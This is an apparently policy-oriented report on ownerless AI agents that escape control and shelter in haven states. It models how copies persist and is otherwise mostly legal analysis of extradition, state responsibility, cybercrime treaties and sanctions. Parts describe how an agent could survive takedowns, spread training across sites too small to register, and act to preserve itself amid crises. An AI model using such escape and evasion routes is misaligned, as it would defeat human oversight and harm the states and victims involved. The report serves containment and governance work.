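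A simple model, similar to a reservoir feeding a leaking pond, shows when that loss makes a haven necessary. Let *N* be the number of copies outside the haven. They multiply at a rate *g* per week, and companies and police remove them at a rate *r*. The haven sends out *s* new copies a week. Then

**weekly change in N = s + (g − r) × N**

If *r* is greater than *g*, the outside population settles where the change is zero:

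**N = s ÷ (r − g)**

With the invented figures *g* = 0.1, *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 100, the population settles at 500 copies. Each week it loses 150 copies, makes 50 itself and receives 100 from the haven. If the haven closes, *s* drops to zero and the population halves about every 3.5 weeks. After about seven months, roughly one copy is left.

| Change to the example | Outside population settles at |
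|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| The haven sends half as many copies (*s* = 50) | 250 |
| Other countries remove copies twice as fast (*r* = 0.6) | 200 |
| Copies outside multiply twice as fast (*g* = 0.2) | 1,000 |
| Copies outside multiply faster than they disappear (*g* = 0.4) | No limit, even without a haven |

People who think territory hardly matters are in effect assuming that *g* is at least as large as *r*. If so, a haven gives the agent little more than a head start. Those who think scattered copies stay weak assume that *r* is larger, in which case the population outside the haven cannot last without a steady supply of new copies. Nobody has measured either rate for AI agents. Judging by its stable numbers, Mozi's two rates are about equal. Conficker's were almost equal during its decline, when the number of infected machines fell by about 0.9% a week. At that rate, a source adding 100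 machines a week could have sustained about 11,000 infected machines.

In the example, doubling the removal rate reduces the population more than halving the haven's output does. Cooperating countries could therefore limit the damage from a haven they cannot close by getting much better at finding copies on their own territory.

The model assumes that the rates stay constant, that copies disappear independently of one another, and that the haven never runs out of machines or money. Several things could break these assumptions:

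- A larger population attracts more attention, which raises *r*. It also uses up the servers that are easy to rent or steal, which lowers *g*. Growth would then slow down before it reached the "no limit" in the table.
- Copies in the haven could study how the others got caught and send out replacements that are harder to find. This lowers *r*.
- Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a single discovery might remove nearly all of them in a day. Without a haven, that could be the end of the agent. With one, the population in the example would be back to half its old size in 3.5 weeks.

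New copies could also come from within a country, either from people who download published weights and keep launching agents or from a hidden cluster of chips. If that country cooperates, the police could shut down either source once they found it.

### Which functions need territory

An agent running on a single rented server almost anywhere can steal or earn money. Protected territory matters more for work that needs a lot of hardware in one place for a long time.

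| Function | Does it need protected territory? |
|---|---|
| Running a few copies | No, if the agent can keep renting or stealing servers |
| Stealing, working online and holding cryptocurrency | No |
| Storing weights for years | Not strictly, but it makes storage much safer |
| Running thousands of copies on large groups of servers | Usually, because the site is expensive and hard to hide |
| Training a leading model | Almost certainly, because it takes thousands of chips for months |

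If a developer has published the weights, other people will keep copies regardless of what happens to the agent. The agent's own additions, such as what it has learned from further training, its records and its passwords, are easier to lose. A cloud company may delete the files when payments stop. A small server in a haven could keep running and launch new copies after the other copies had disappeared.

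An operator might also try to divide training among many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement under which countries would register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the proposal did not adequately address training spread across sites too small to require registration. Russia's estimated 8,000 H100s, for example, would fill 500 sites of 16 chips each.

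Those sites would have to keep exchanging training updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full update at 16 bits per parameter is 2,000 gigabytes, which takes more than four hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Engineers can compress updates and send them less often, so distance does not rule out training. Losing sites could be a bigger problem. If other countries found them at the rate in the reservoir example, about 130 of the 500 would be gone after the first week, and the operator would have to replace expensive hardware for each site lost.

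## What can international law demand of a state that shelters an ownerless agent?

Police in a cooperating country can seize an ownerless agent's servers, but foreign police have no power in a haven. Other governments can ask the host state to help with their criminal investigations, and they can also argue that it has broken international law by sheltering the agent.

### Where police power stops

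A state may make laws about conduct abroad. The United States, for example, can make it a crime for someone in Moscow to break into a computer in Texas. But American police cannot arrest the hacker in Moscow or search a building there unless Russia agrees. Enforcement jurisdiction, the power to arrest, search and seize, ends at a state's border unless the other state consents. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in its 1927 judgment on a collision between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish ship.

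A state may still break the rule if it acts over the internet. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with fake job interviews, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. An American judge admitted the evidence, but Russia's FSB later opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents. States still disagree about whether copying files in this way is unlawful. Shutting down an AI agent on a server in Russia would be harder to defend, because it would interfere with the server.

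### Why extradition fails

Extradition is the formal handover of a suspect from one state to another. A request can fail for several reasons:

- **No treaty.** Many countries extradite only to states with which they have a treaty. The United States has none with Russia.
- **No dual criminality.** The act usually has to be a crime in both countries. Breaking into computers normally is, but running an unauthorised AI model may not be.
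- **A political exception.** The host can refuse if it considers the offence political or thinks the other state is persecuting the suspect.
- **Nationality.** Many countries do not hand over their own citizens.

Article 63 of Russia's constitution forbids extraditing people whom other states persecute for their political convictions, or for acts that are not crimes in Russia. Article 61 forbids extraditing Russian citizens. Russia can still try its citizens at home, as it did with members of REvil, and many treaties require a country that refuses to extradite a citizen to consider trying them itself.

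An extradition request also has to name a person. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent has no legal personhood and cannot have the guilty mind that most crimes require. Even a host state that wanted to help therefore could not extradite the agent.

### What a state can still request

A state can request mutual legal assistance even when there is no suspect to hand over. A prosecutor usually sends the request through the justice ministry to its counterpart in the host state. Officials there check it, obtain a court order if they need one, and have the local police carry it out. This often takes months. The host can typically refuse if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty or security, which gives an unwilling government an easy excuse. Russia turned down Estonia's request after the cyberattacks of 2007.

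A foreign prosecutor could ask the host to seize the servers. Some legal systems let courts confiscate property without convicting anyone, and American prosecutors used such a procedure against the bitcoin they linked to Chen Zhi. But a judge in the host state might ask whose crime the servers were used for, if no person had committed one.

The prosecutor could also ask the host to **preserve data**. Logs and payment records might reveal where other copies are running and who is helping them. But a complete copy of the disks would include the weights, so the police would be making another copy of the agent.

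**Prosecuting human helpers** is the most familiar request, but many helpers may not know whom they are working for. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. Under English law, someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime is an "innocent agent" and normally not guilty. Krook proposes making people who take such jobs strictly liable, meaning guilty without proof of intent, when the risk is common knowledge. A haven's police could not use this rule until the haven passed a similar law, and until then a technician who replaces an agent's chips there may be doing nothing illegal.

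### Who answers for an AI agent?

To hold anyone responsible, a court has to know which AI caused the harm and for whom it was acting. The main example in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is a homeowner whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant launches 17 copies of itself, which work with other companies' models and end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Investigators cannot tell which AI approved this, or even how many agents took part.

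Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a human who should answer for them, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another so that a court can penalise the right one. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, which would need a secure digital certificate for every legal act. Investigators could trace the certificate to the owner. The company would also hold the money and compute that its AIs need, so a fine would give the AIs a reason to obey the law.

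An ownerless agent in a haven would escape most of this scheme because it has no owner to register and foreign courts cannot seize its compute. The scheme might still make it harder for the agent to buy services abroad, as might Dean Ball's persistent identifiers.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the questions a court must answer about an agent's acts, starting with which legal person the agent acts for. An ownerless agent has no such person. Victims could sue the developer that lost control of it, but Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Even a successful suit could compensate the victims and leave the agent running.

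### The Corfu Channel case

The main precedent for holding a host state responsible is the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors died. Britain and Albania took the dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

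Britain had to show that Albania knew about the mines. The ICJ (1949) ruled that controlling a territory does not prove knowledge of everything that happens there. But it also held that a foreign state may rely on circumstantial evidence, because it cannot investigate freely inside another state's borders. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast. In a test on a moonless night, observers at an Albanian lookout point could see and hear a small ship with its lights off.

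A foreign government could establish that the host state knows about an AI agent by sending it the data centre's address and evidence of what is running there. Without such a warning, the government would need indirect evidence of knowledge, like the lookout posts. Officials would have had to approve the large grid connection that a 10-megawatt site needs, but they could plausibly have missed a single server.

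The judgment also limits what the victim may do. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes and cut 22 mines loose. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before someone removed it. The judges unanimously found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, although they accepted Albania's failures as an extenuating circumstance. A government that broke into a haven's servers to stop anyone moving the agent's weights would make much the same argument.

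The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states consent, and it has no police to enforce its judgments. It ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000, but the two countries did not settle the matter until 1992.

### Does due diligence apply online?

The Corfu Channel duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used to harm other states is now usually called due diligence. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a survey by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, shows that governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. Australia, France, Germany and Japan are among those that say it does, while Britain, Israel, Canada and New Zealand have described it as a voluntary norm. Sceptics argue that governments supervise polluting power plants much more closely than they supervise private computers, so a duty that developed for power plants may not suit computers.

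China stated in 2021 that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests. Other governments could quote this to Beijing if an agent were running in China.

Even the supporters ask only for reasonable effort. The African Union says what a state must do depends on its capacity, and Denmark thinks the harm must be significant. Austria would not require constant monitoring, but it expects a state that learns of an attack to at least inform the victim. It says, for example, that a state breaks international law if it knows a ransomware group is operating on its territory, receives a complaint and refuses to investigate.

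Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says the duty arguably covers AI agents too, whether the harm comes from misuse or malfunction. The host state could be at fault even if the agent has no owner, because the breach is the state's own failure to act.

### When the agent's acts count as the state's

A state that does too little about an agent is usually responsible only for that failure, but in some circumstances it is also responsible for the agent's attacks, as if it had carried them out. Lawyers call this attribution. The usual rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments mostly treat their attribution rules as binding custom.

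**State organs.** Under article 4, anything an army or intelligence service does is an act of the state, and under article 7 this is true even if it exceeds its orders. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies article 4 to autonomous systems that a military cyber command uses, because the action is then the state's whether a person or a machine carried it out.

**Instructions, direction or control.** Article 8 covers private people who act for a state. The ICJ interpreted this idea strictly in 1986, in a case about the contras, rebels whom the United States supported against Nicaragua's government. The International Law Commission (2001) explains in its commentary that the United States was responsible for its own support, but the contras' general dependence on that support did not make everything they did an American act. To be responsible for such a group's conduct,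 a state needs "effective control" of the particular operation. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups.

**Adoption.** Article 11 attributes private conduct to a state that acknowledges and adopts it as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ held Iran responsible.

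*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, concludes that effective control is still the prevailing test for attributing a cyber operation to a state. Harbouring hackers, tolerating them or giving them money and tools does not meet that test. The report also mentions a suggestion that a state might adopt an operation by using its own cyber forces to shield it.

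Article 8 refers to "a person or group of persons", and an ownerless agent is neither. A court might treat the agent as a tool of the official who instructed it, or extend the article by analogy. No court has decided this. The table assumes that a court would do one or the other.

| What the host does | Has it breached due diligence? | Are the attacks its own acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts the agent without any reason to know | No | No |
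| Ignores it after a detailed foreign warning | Yes, if the duty is binding and the harm is serious | No |
| Refuses requests and puts guards on the building | Yes, on the same conditions | Probably not |
| Publicly endorses the attacks, or shields them with its own cyber forces | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes if it clearly adopts them; shielding alone is disputed |
| Asks the agent to attack a particular ministry | Yes, on the same conditions | Probably, but only for that attack |
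| Runs the agent through its army | It answers for the attacks directly | Yes, even if the agent exceeds its orders |

The host could cut the agent's power at any time, but this probably does not amount to effective control. Police, for example, can stop many criminals whose operations they do not direct. The agent's use of government computers would not settle the matter either. CCDCOE's *Scenario 05* finds that an attack cannot be attributed to a government just because it was launched partly from that government's network.

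These rules give a host state a reason to avoid instructing the agent. It can still take the agent's money and stolen files, and it would be responsible for negligence at most. Proving that it did more would be difficult, and states do not agree on what proof they owe one another. The Chinese members of Chen's group think the victim must generally produce the evidence, even outside court. The European members would apply a formal burden of proof only in a court or similar procedure.

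### Lawful responses short of force

A victim state can protest and demand that the host stop the breach, promise not to repeat it and pay for the damage. It can also take unfriendly steps that are always lawful, such as expelling diplomats or ending aid. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but a host that is a permanent member, such as Russia or China, can veto them.

Countermeasures go further. These are acts that would normally be illegal but are allowed in response to another state's breach. The victim might suspend a trade agreement with the host, or enter the data centre's network and disconnect the agent. Articles 49 to 53 set these limits:

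- The aim must be to make the host comply, and the measures must end once it does.
- The victim must first call on the host to comply. It must also announce the measures and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights.
- The measures must be proportionate and cannot involve force.
- As far as possible, they must allow both sides to return to normal afterwards.

Unlike disconnecting a server, deleting the agent's weights is not easy to reverse unless somebody keeps a copy, which would defeat the purpose of deleting them. The victim could reply that the host has no right to keep the agent running, but other customers' data on the same machines would need protection.

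A countermeasure also requires an earlier breach. A government that regards due diligence as voluntary would struggle to claim that the host's failure to exercise it was a breach. Britain and Israel could face this difficulty if they wanted to act against an agent in a haven.

A state can plead necessity even if the host has not breached international law. Article 25 excuses an otherwise illegal act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously harm another state's essential interests, and the state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the danger. The host might argue that the United States contributed by letting an American company test the agent with weak security.

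### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

The UN Charter forbids the use of force on another state's territory. The main exceptions are the host's consent, authorisation from the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments think self-defence also covers strikes on a non-state group in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop it. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, a 2023 law journal article by Terranova, traces this argument through South Africa's action in Zambia in 1980, Israel's in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey's in Iraq in 1996. The United States relied on the same argument when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

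The doctrine is controversial because the victim state decides for itself that the host has failed, then uses force against a country that may not have attacked anyone. Terranova worries most about poor countries, few of which could stop an advanced AI system. The word "unable" would expose them to foreign strikes for lacking technology, so she recommends dropping it from the doctrine. This would protect a weak government that was trying to help, but not a state that could act but refused.

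A state harmed by an agent in a haven might not meet the other conditions for using force in self-defence. Stealing cryptocurrency is a crime but not an armed attack, which usually involves deaths, serious injuries or major physical damage. In RAND's exercise, the agent killed 26 people in Los Angeles, which would come much closer to an armed attack. Force must also be necessary, and that is hard to show if destroying one data centre would leave copies running elsewhere.

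### A data centre in a nuclear-armed state

Zambia, Lebanon and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Pakistan did, but the raid on bin Laden was a brief operation against one man, and Pakistan was officially an American partner. India also struck militants in Pakistan in 2019 and 2025, after accusing it of failing to act against them. Pakistan retaliated militarily both times, and in 2025 the fighting lasted four days. These cases show that such strikes do not always lead to nuclear war, but that a nuclear-armed host may hit back.

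Russia or China would have more reason to fear a strike on a data centre than Pakistan had to fear the bin Laden raid. The data centre might also run military software or belong to a defence contractor. Officials would have minutes to decide whether the missiles were aimed at a rogue agent, the country's AI industry or the systems that control its nuclear weapons. They might never have believed the agent was ownerless. Panda's warning about catalytic war applies here, because an agent acting to preserve itself could benefit from the confusion.

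The legal test is the same whether or not the host has nuclear weapons, but using force against a nuclear-armed host could do far more harm. If an agent were stealing $10 billion a year and a strike had a 30% chance of stopping it, the expected saving would be $3 billion a year, which would not justify even a 1% risk of a nuclear war that could kill millions. A strike would make sense only if the agent threatened harm on a similar scale. The attacker could lower the risk by warning Moscow or Beijing first, but that would give the host, or the agent, time to move the weights.

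## Do the two cybercrime treaties reach an agent that nobody owns?

Two treaties set out how countries should help one another investigate computer crime. The older is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention after the city where governments signed it in 2001. The Council is a human-rights organisation with 46 members, but other countries can join the convention too. The newer is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and governments began signing in Hanoi in October 2025.

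In the UN treaty's preamble, governments say they are "determined to deny safe havens to those who engage in cybercrime" by prosecuting them. That is difficult with an ownerless agent, because there may be nobody to prosecute. But both treaties also provide for powers over computers and data that police can use without a defendant.

### Who has joined

The Budapest Convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Another 13 countries, including South Korea, Malaysia and Mexico, had been invited to join. Russia has always refused to join. According to The Cipher Brief, it regards the duty to cooperate in cross-border investigations as a violation of its sovereignty, and it proposed a UN treaty instead.

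The UN treaty is not yet in force and will take effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) counted 96 signatures in early December 2026 but only three ratifications, by Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam. After the signing ceremony, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, had expected the treaty to reach 40 ratifications before long.

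Russia intends to ratify, and a senior senator told TASS in April that he expected it to do so by the end of the year. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that the government will attach reservations, though it is not yet known how substantial they will be.

The UN column below follows the list of signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

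| Country | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Party | Not signed |
| Russia | Not a party | Signed, plans to ratify |
| China | Not a party | Signed |
| Iran | Not a party | Signed |
| North Korea | Not a party | Signed |
| Myanmar | Not a party | Not signed by late September 2026 |

The United States therefore shares neither treaty with any other country in the table. Even if the UN treaty takes effect, American prosecutors cannot use it unless the United States joins.

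### Crimes that require intent

Each party to the UN treaty must make certain acts crimes under its own law. The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces the text. An AI agent could do most of what these articles describe:

- breaking into a computer system (article 7);
- damaging, deleting or altering data (article 9);
- seriously hindering a system (article 10);
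- obtaining or supplying hacking tools or stolen passwords for such attacks (article 11);
- theft or fraud by computer (article 13);
- laundering the proceeds (article 17).

The Budapest Convention has close equivalents for all of these except laundering. Under both treaties, each act is a crime only if someone commits it intentionally, and some offences require a further purpose. Computer fraud requires a dishonest intention to gain something for oneself or another person. Countries may also narrow some offences. For example, Azerbaijan will punish a break-in only if the intruder got past security measures and had a dishonest or similar purpose.

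An AI agent cannot have a guilty mind in law, so a prosecutor would have to find a person or company behind it. No court is known to have applied either treaty to an agent that nobody owns, so what follows is inference from the treaties' texts.

The developer that lost control of the agent would be easy to find but hard to convict, because careless security is not intentional hacking. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention makes companies liable for poor supervision, but only if it allowed a person under the company's authority to commit an offence for the company's benefit, and an escaped agent is not a person. A country could still punish the developer under its own negligence laws, but neither treaty requires countries to have negligence laws that cover this case.

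Someone who released an agent to rob banks would be using it as a tool, much as someone who releases a computer worm does, and the treaties would cover that. Dean Ball met people who want to release agents as performance art, and they would be harder to convict. They could say that they gave the agent no criminal goal. Article 11 also requires a program to be "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, and a general-purpose model is not. The outcome might depend on whether the country's courts treat people who foresee a crime and go ahead anyway as having intended it.

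A data-centre owner who learns what the agent is doing and keeps taking its money looks like an accomplice. Both treaties cover accomplices, but an accomplice normally has to help with somebody's offence, and a defence lawyer could argue that nobody committed one. The same argument could defeat a laundering charge, because the UN treaty defines the proceeds of crime as property obtained through "the commission of an offence". A prosecutor might reply that the data-centre owner, once they knew what the agent was doing, was using it as a tool. That argument would be more convincing if the owner took a share of what the agent stole.

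If a company owns the data centre, article 18 of the UN treaty requires parties to be able to hold the company liable too. They may choose criminal, civil or administrative penalties, so the company might face only a fine.

### Powers that need no suspect

The UN treaty provides police powers for "specific criminal investigations or proceedings", and an investigation can begin before anyone knows who the culprit is. Police who trace a break-in to a server may not know for weeks whether a person or an AI agent was responsible. When they ask another country for help, they must describe the facts but need to identify a person only "where possible and appropriate".

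The treaty also counts programs as electronic data, so its powers over data almost certainly cover an agent's weights and the software that runs it. Police in each party must be able to do the following:

1. **Preserve data.** They can order a hosting company to keep specified data for up to 90 days, and can renew the order if their law allows it. If another party requests this, they must keep the data for at least 60 days.
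2. **Trace connections.** Records of where messages came from and went can identify the next company in the chain, and perhaps other copies of the agent.
3. **Search and seize.** They can take the machines, copy the data, and "render inaccessible or remove" it.
4. **Get help from staff.** They can order anyone who knows how the system works, such as an administrator, to explain it.
5. **Confiscate equipment.** Courts can permanently take equipment used in an offence, though the rights of innocent owners remain protected.

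Seizing the machines would stop the agent, but preserving the data alone would leave it running and might alert it. Foreign authorities can ask the hosting company not to tell its customer, but here the customer is the agent itself, which is running on the machine and might notice police copying the disks.

Confiscation is less certain than seizure because a court would have to find that an offence had occurred. If investigators concluded that no human was responsible, a judge might also ask why the investigation was still open. The investigators could answer that they were looking for whoever released the agent.

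Both treaties require each party to run a contact point that is available at all times, so that evidence does not disappear while a formal request passes through several ministries. Contact points give technical advice and help preserve data and locate suspects. Under the UN treaty, they can also help provide data to avert an emergency, which means a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. An agent that disabled a hospital's equipment would create such a risk, but one that emptied cryptocurrency exchanges probably would not.

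Under article 32 of the Budapest Convention, police in one member country may copy data stored in another without asking its government, provided that someone with the legal authority to disclose the data agrees. Russia has long objected to this article. If nobody owns the agent, it is unclear who could agree, since the customer named on the contract may not exist. The article also covers only access to data, so police could not use it to delete the agent. The UN treaty has no equivalent, and its article 5 gives states no right to exercise police powers on one another's territory.

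The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2022, would let investigators ask foreign companies directly for a customer's details and would speed up help in emergencies. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and by June 2026 it had four, from Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. Another 48 countries, including the United States, had signed but not ratified it. According to a paper on the website of the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh, the UN treaty could not have included such tools.

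### The same agent in Serbia and in Russia

Suppose an agent robs a French bank from four servers that it rents in Serbia. Both countries are parties to the Budapest Convention, so the case might go like this:

1. French police call the Serbian contact point, which gets the hosting company to preserve its logs and payment records.
2. The logs show a connection to another copy in the Netherlands, also a party, and the French police ask the Dutch contact point for the same help.
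3. France formally asks both countries to seize the servers, describing the crime as a break-in and fraud by an unknown person.
4. Judges approve the requests, and Serbian and Dutch police unplug the machines on the same morning.

The police have stopped both copies without charging anyone. The treaty does not settle what should happen to the weights afterwards. If the hosting company did nothing wrong, it could ask for its servers back, and the police would have to wipe them first.

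Now suppose the four servers are in Russia. France could request help under older agreements on legal assistance, but neither cybercrime treaty would oblige Russia to provide it. Russia has not joined the Budapest Convention, and its signature on the UN treaty does not yet commit it to helping with investigations.

Suppose instead that the UN treaty is in force and France and Russia have both ratified it. The treaty would require Russia to have a contact point and laws that allowed its police to seize the servers. But Russia could still refuse the French request if it thought helping was likely to prejudice its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests" (*ordre public* roughly means public policy). It could also refuse if the act was not a crime under Russian law, and Russian officials might argue that a break-in with no human behind it was not a crime. The Budapest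 Convention has similar exceptions, so Serbia could have refused too.

Russia would have to consult France before refusing and give reasons for the refusal. A written refusal would at least prove that Russian officials knew about the agent, which would help France argue that Russia had failed in its duty of due diligence.

France could do little more under the treaty. The parties will meet regularly to review how countries are applying it, but Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* notes that this review is not meant to punish anyone. Article 63 lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice, but a country can opt out when it joins. All three countries that have ratified the treaty did so, and Russia could do the same. Neither treaty lets a government switch off a machine in another country or order that country to do it.

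### The human-rights objections

Critics of the UN treaty worry mainly that governments could use it to repress people. Parties must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Some countries punish criticism of the government that severely. Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that the treaty would give more power to abusive governments at a time when more of them were pursuing critics abroad. According to CEPA, an American think tank, more than 40 governments, including the United States, agreed during the negotiations that it could be misused for repression.

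The treaty could also cause trouble for people who look for rogue agents. Countries can exempt people who enter a system without dishonest intent, but they don't have to, so a researcher who followed an agent onto someone else's server could be committing a crime.

Supporters answer that the treaty contains safeguards. Article 6 rules out reading it as permission to suppress human rights, and a country need not help if it has substantial grounds for believing a request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. They also point to the crimes the treaty could reduce. American diplomats quoted in Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) mentioned ransomware, fraud and break-ins when they backed its adoption. Ghada Waly, then head of the UN's drugs and crime office, called it "a vital tool to fight back together", according to CADE's *UN Convention against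 Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*.

The safeguards depend heavily on the country that receives the request. A democracy can refuse to hand over a dissident's emails, but two authoritarian governments can help each other if their own laws allow it. The broadest ground for refusal, a country's essential interests, also protects havens, because Russia could use it to protect a data centre just as Canada could use it to protect a dissident. The narrower exception for persecution would be less useful to a haven because it covers only people.

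### Proposals for new rules on AI

When the General Assembly adopted the UN treaty, it also asked for negotiations on a protocol that could add more crimes. The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* says that Russia, China and other states had pushed for this. Antipov's *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН* (2026) says that the talks open in Vienna on 18 January 2027.

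Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe governments' submissions so far. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, the criminal use of AI and many other offences, with a catch-all for intentional acts that cause substantial harm. A Russian prosecution official also wants the protocol to define "artificial intelligence", according to РАПСИ's *Генпрокуратура предложила расширить в конвенции ООН перечень киберпреступлений* (2026). China proposes punishing people who intentionally use AI to spread false information.

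The proposals that Anjum and Abdalla describe are about people who use AI, and none deals with an agent acting alone. There is no publicly known proposal to amend the Budapest Convention for such agents either.

Another part of China's submission would allow countries to hold companies liable for providing technical support or payment services if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using those services. That might cover a data-centre owner who deliberately avoided finding out what a customer was doing. A court would still have to decide whether an agent's attacks counted as criminal activity.

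Other governments are more cautious. The United States thinks talks are premature while the main treaty remains untested, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new treaty duties. Britain would first ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements leave a real gap.

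An ownerless agent has a good chance of meeting Britain's test for crimes, since it could rob a bank without anyone being guilty under either treaty. The case for new police powers is weaker, because existing powers can stop an agent in a country that wants to help. The most useful addition might be a duty to disconnect computers running an AI system that nobody controls, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. This duty would make a difference in a haven only if the exception for sovereignty and security were much narrower, and Russia and China would probably resist narrowing it.

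A protocol is unlikely soon because the treaty's parties cannot consider adopting one until at least 60 states have joined, and so far only three have ratified.

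## When have sanctions made states give up people they sheltered?

Governments have sanctioned ransomware groups and the companies that host them. They can also sanction a whole country until it hands over someone it shelters. The UN Security Council sanctioned Libya in 1992, and Libya surrendered two suspects seven years later. In 1999 the Council sanctioned the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, but they did not hand over the person it wanted.

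### Libya and the Lockerbie bombing

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Nine months later another bomb destroyed a French airliner, UTA Flight 772, over Niger, killing 170. In November 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the Lockerbie bombing. According to Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?*, the two governments demanded that Libya surrender the suspects, accept responsibility for its officials' actions, disclose what it knew, pay compensation and give up terrorism.

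The Security Council backed them in four resolutions:

- **731 (January 1992)** urged Libya to meet the American, British and French demands.
- **748 (March 1992)** banned flights to and from Libya, along with sales of weapons and aircraft parts. It also barred other countries from servicing or insuring Libyan aircraft.
- **883 (November 1993)** froze Libyan funds abroad, except income from oil and farm exports, and banned sales of some oil and gas equipment.
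- **1192 (August 1998)** accepted a trial in the Netherlands and set the terms for suspending the sanctions.

The Council never banned Libya's oil exports, which *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (Hurd, 2005) calls the logical target for seriously hurting the government. Libya's exports still fell by 11% in 1992 and 24% in 1993. Jentleson and Whytock report that the economy shrank by 30% in 1993 and that inflation reached 50% in 1994. The sanctions caused only part of this. Oil prices were falling, and Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, ran the economy badly. A Washington Institute analysis traces the crisis to problems that began before the sanctions.

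Gaddafi offered a trial in a neutral country in March 1992, the same month the Council imposed its first sanctions. In December 1994 Libya bought full-page newspaper advertisements proposing that a Scottish court try the men in The Hague. The United States and Britain rejected this, but in August 1998 they proposed almost the same plan themselves. Under their plan, three Scottish judges would sit without a jury at Camp Zeist, a disused American base in the Netherlands.

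Gaddafi still feared that the trial would turn into an investigation of his government. In February 1999 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, assured him in a letter that Britain and the United States would not use the suspects to undermine it or have them questioned about anything outside the case. The two men flew to the Netherlands on 5 April, and the sanctions stopped that day. *Security Council resolution 1192 (1998) on Lockerbie case* required no further vote, only a report from Annan that the men had arrived and that Libya had satisfied the French investigators.

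In January 2001 the court convicted one man and acquitted the other. The Council lifted the sanctions permanently in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to pay the Lockerbie families $2.7 billion. Dawn reported that France had threatened a veto until the UTA families won a promise of more money. The United States abstained and kept its own sanctions, mainly because of Libya's weapons programmes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Lifts Sanctions Imposed on Libya After Terrorist Bombings* (2003).

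### Why Libya agreed

Economic damage gave Gaddafi a reason to want a deal. He survived an attempted coup in 1993, and fighting with Islamist groups killed about 600 people between 1995 and 1998. But the economy had its worst year in 1993, so the damage does not explain why he waited until 1999 to surrender the two Lockerbie suspects.

By then the sanctions were breaking down. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity declared that its members could ignore the flight ban from September, and several African governments then sent planes to Tripoli. Hurd argues that this alarmed Washington and London because open defiance could weaken the Security Council in later disputes. Madeleine Albright, then the US secretary of state, wrote in her memoirs that the two governments looked for other options as "our prospects for maintaining sanctions dimmed". This explains why they changed their position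 but makes Libya's decision more puzzling, since Gaddafi could have waited for the sanctions to collapse.

The terms of the trial help to explain why he did not wait. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that threats fail when the target expects punishment whatever it does. A host's choice can be written as a simple condition. It gives someone up when

**(p − q) × H > G**

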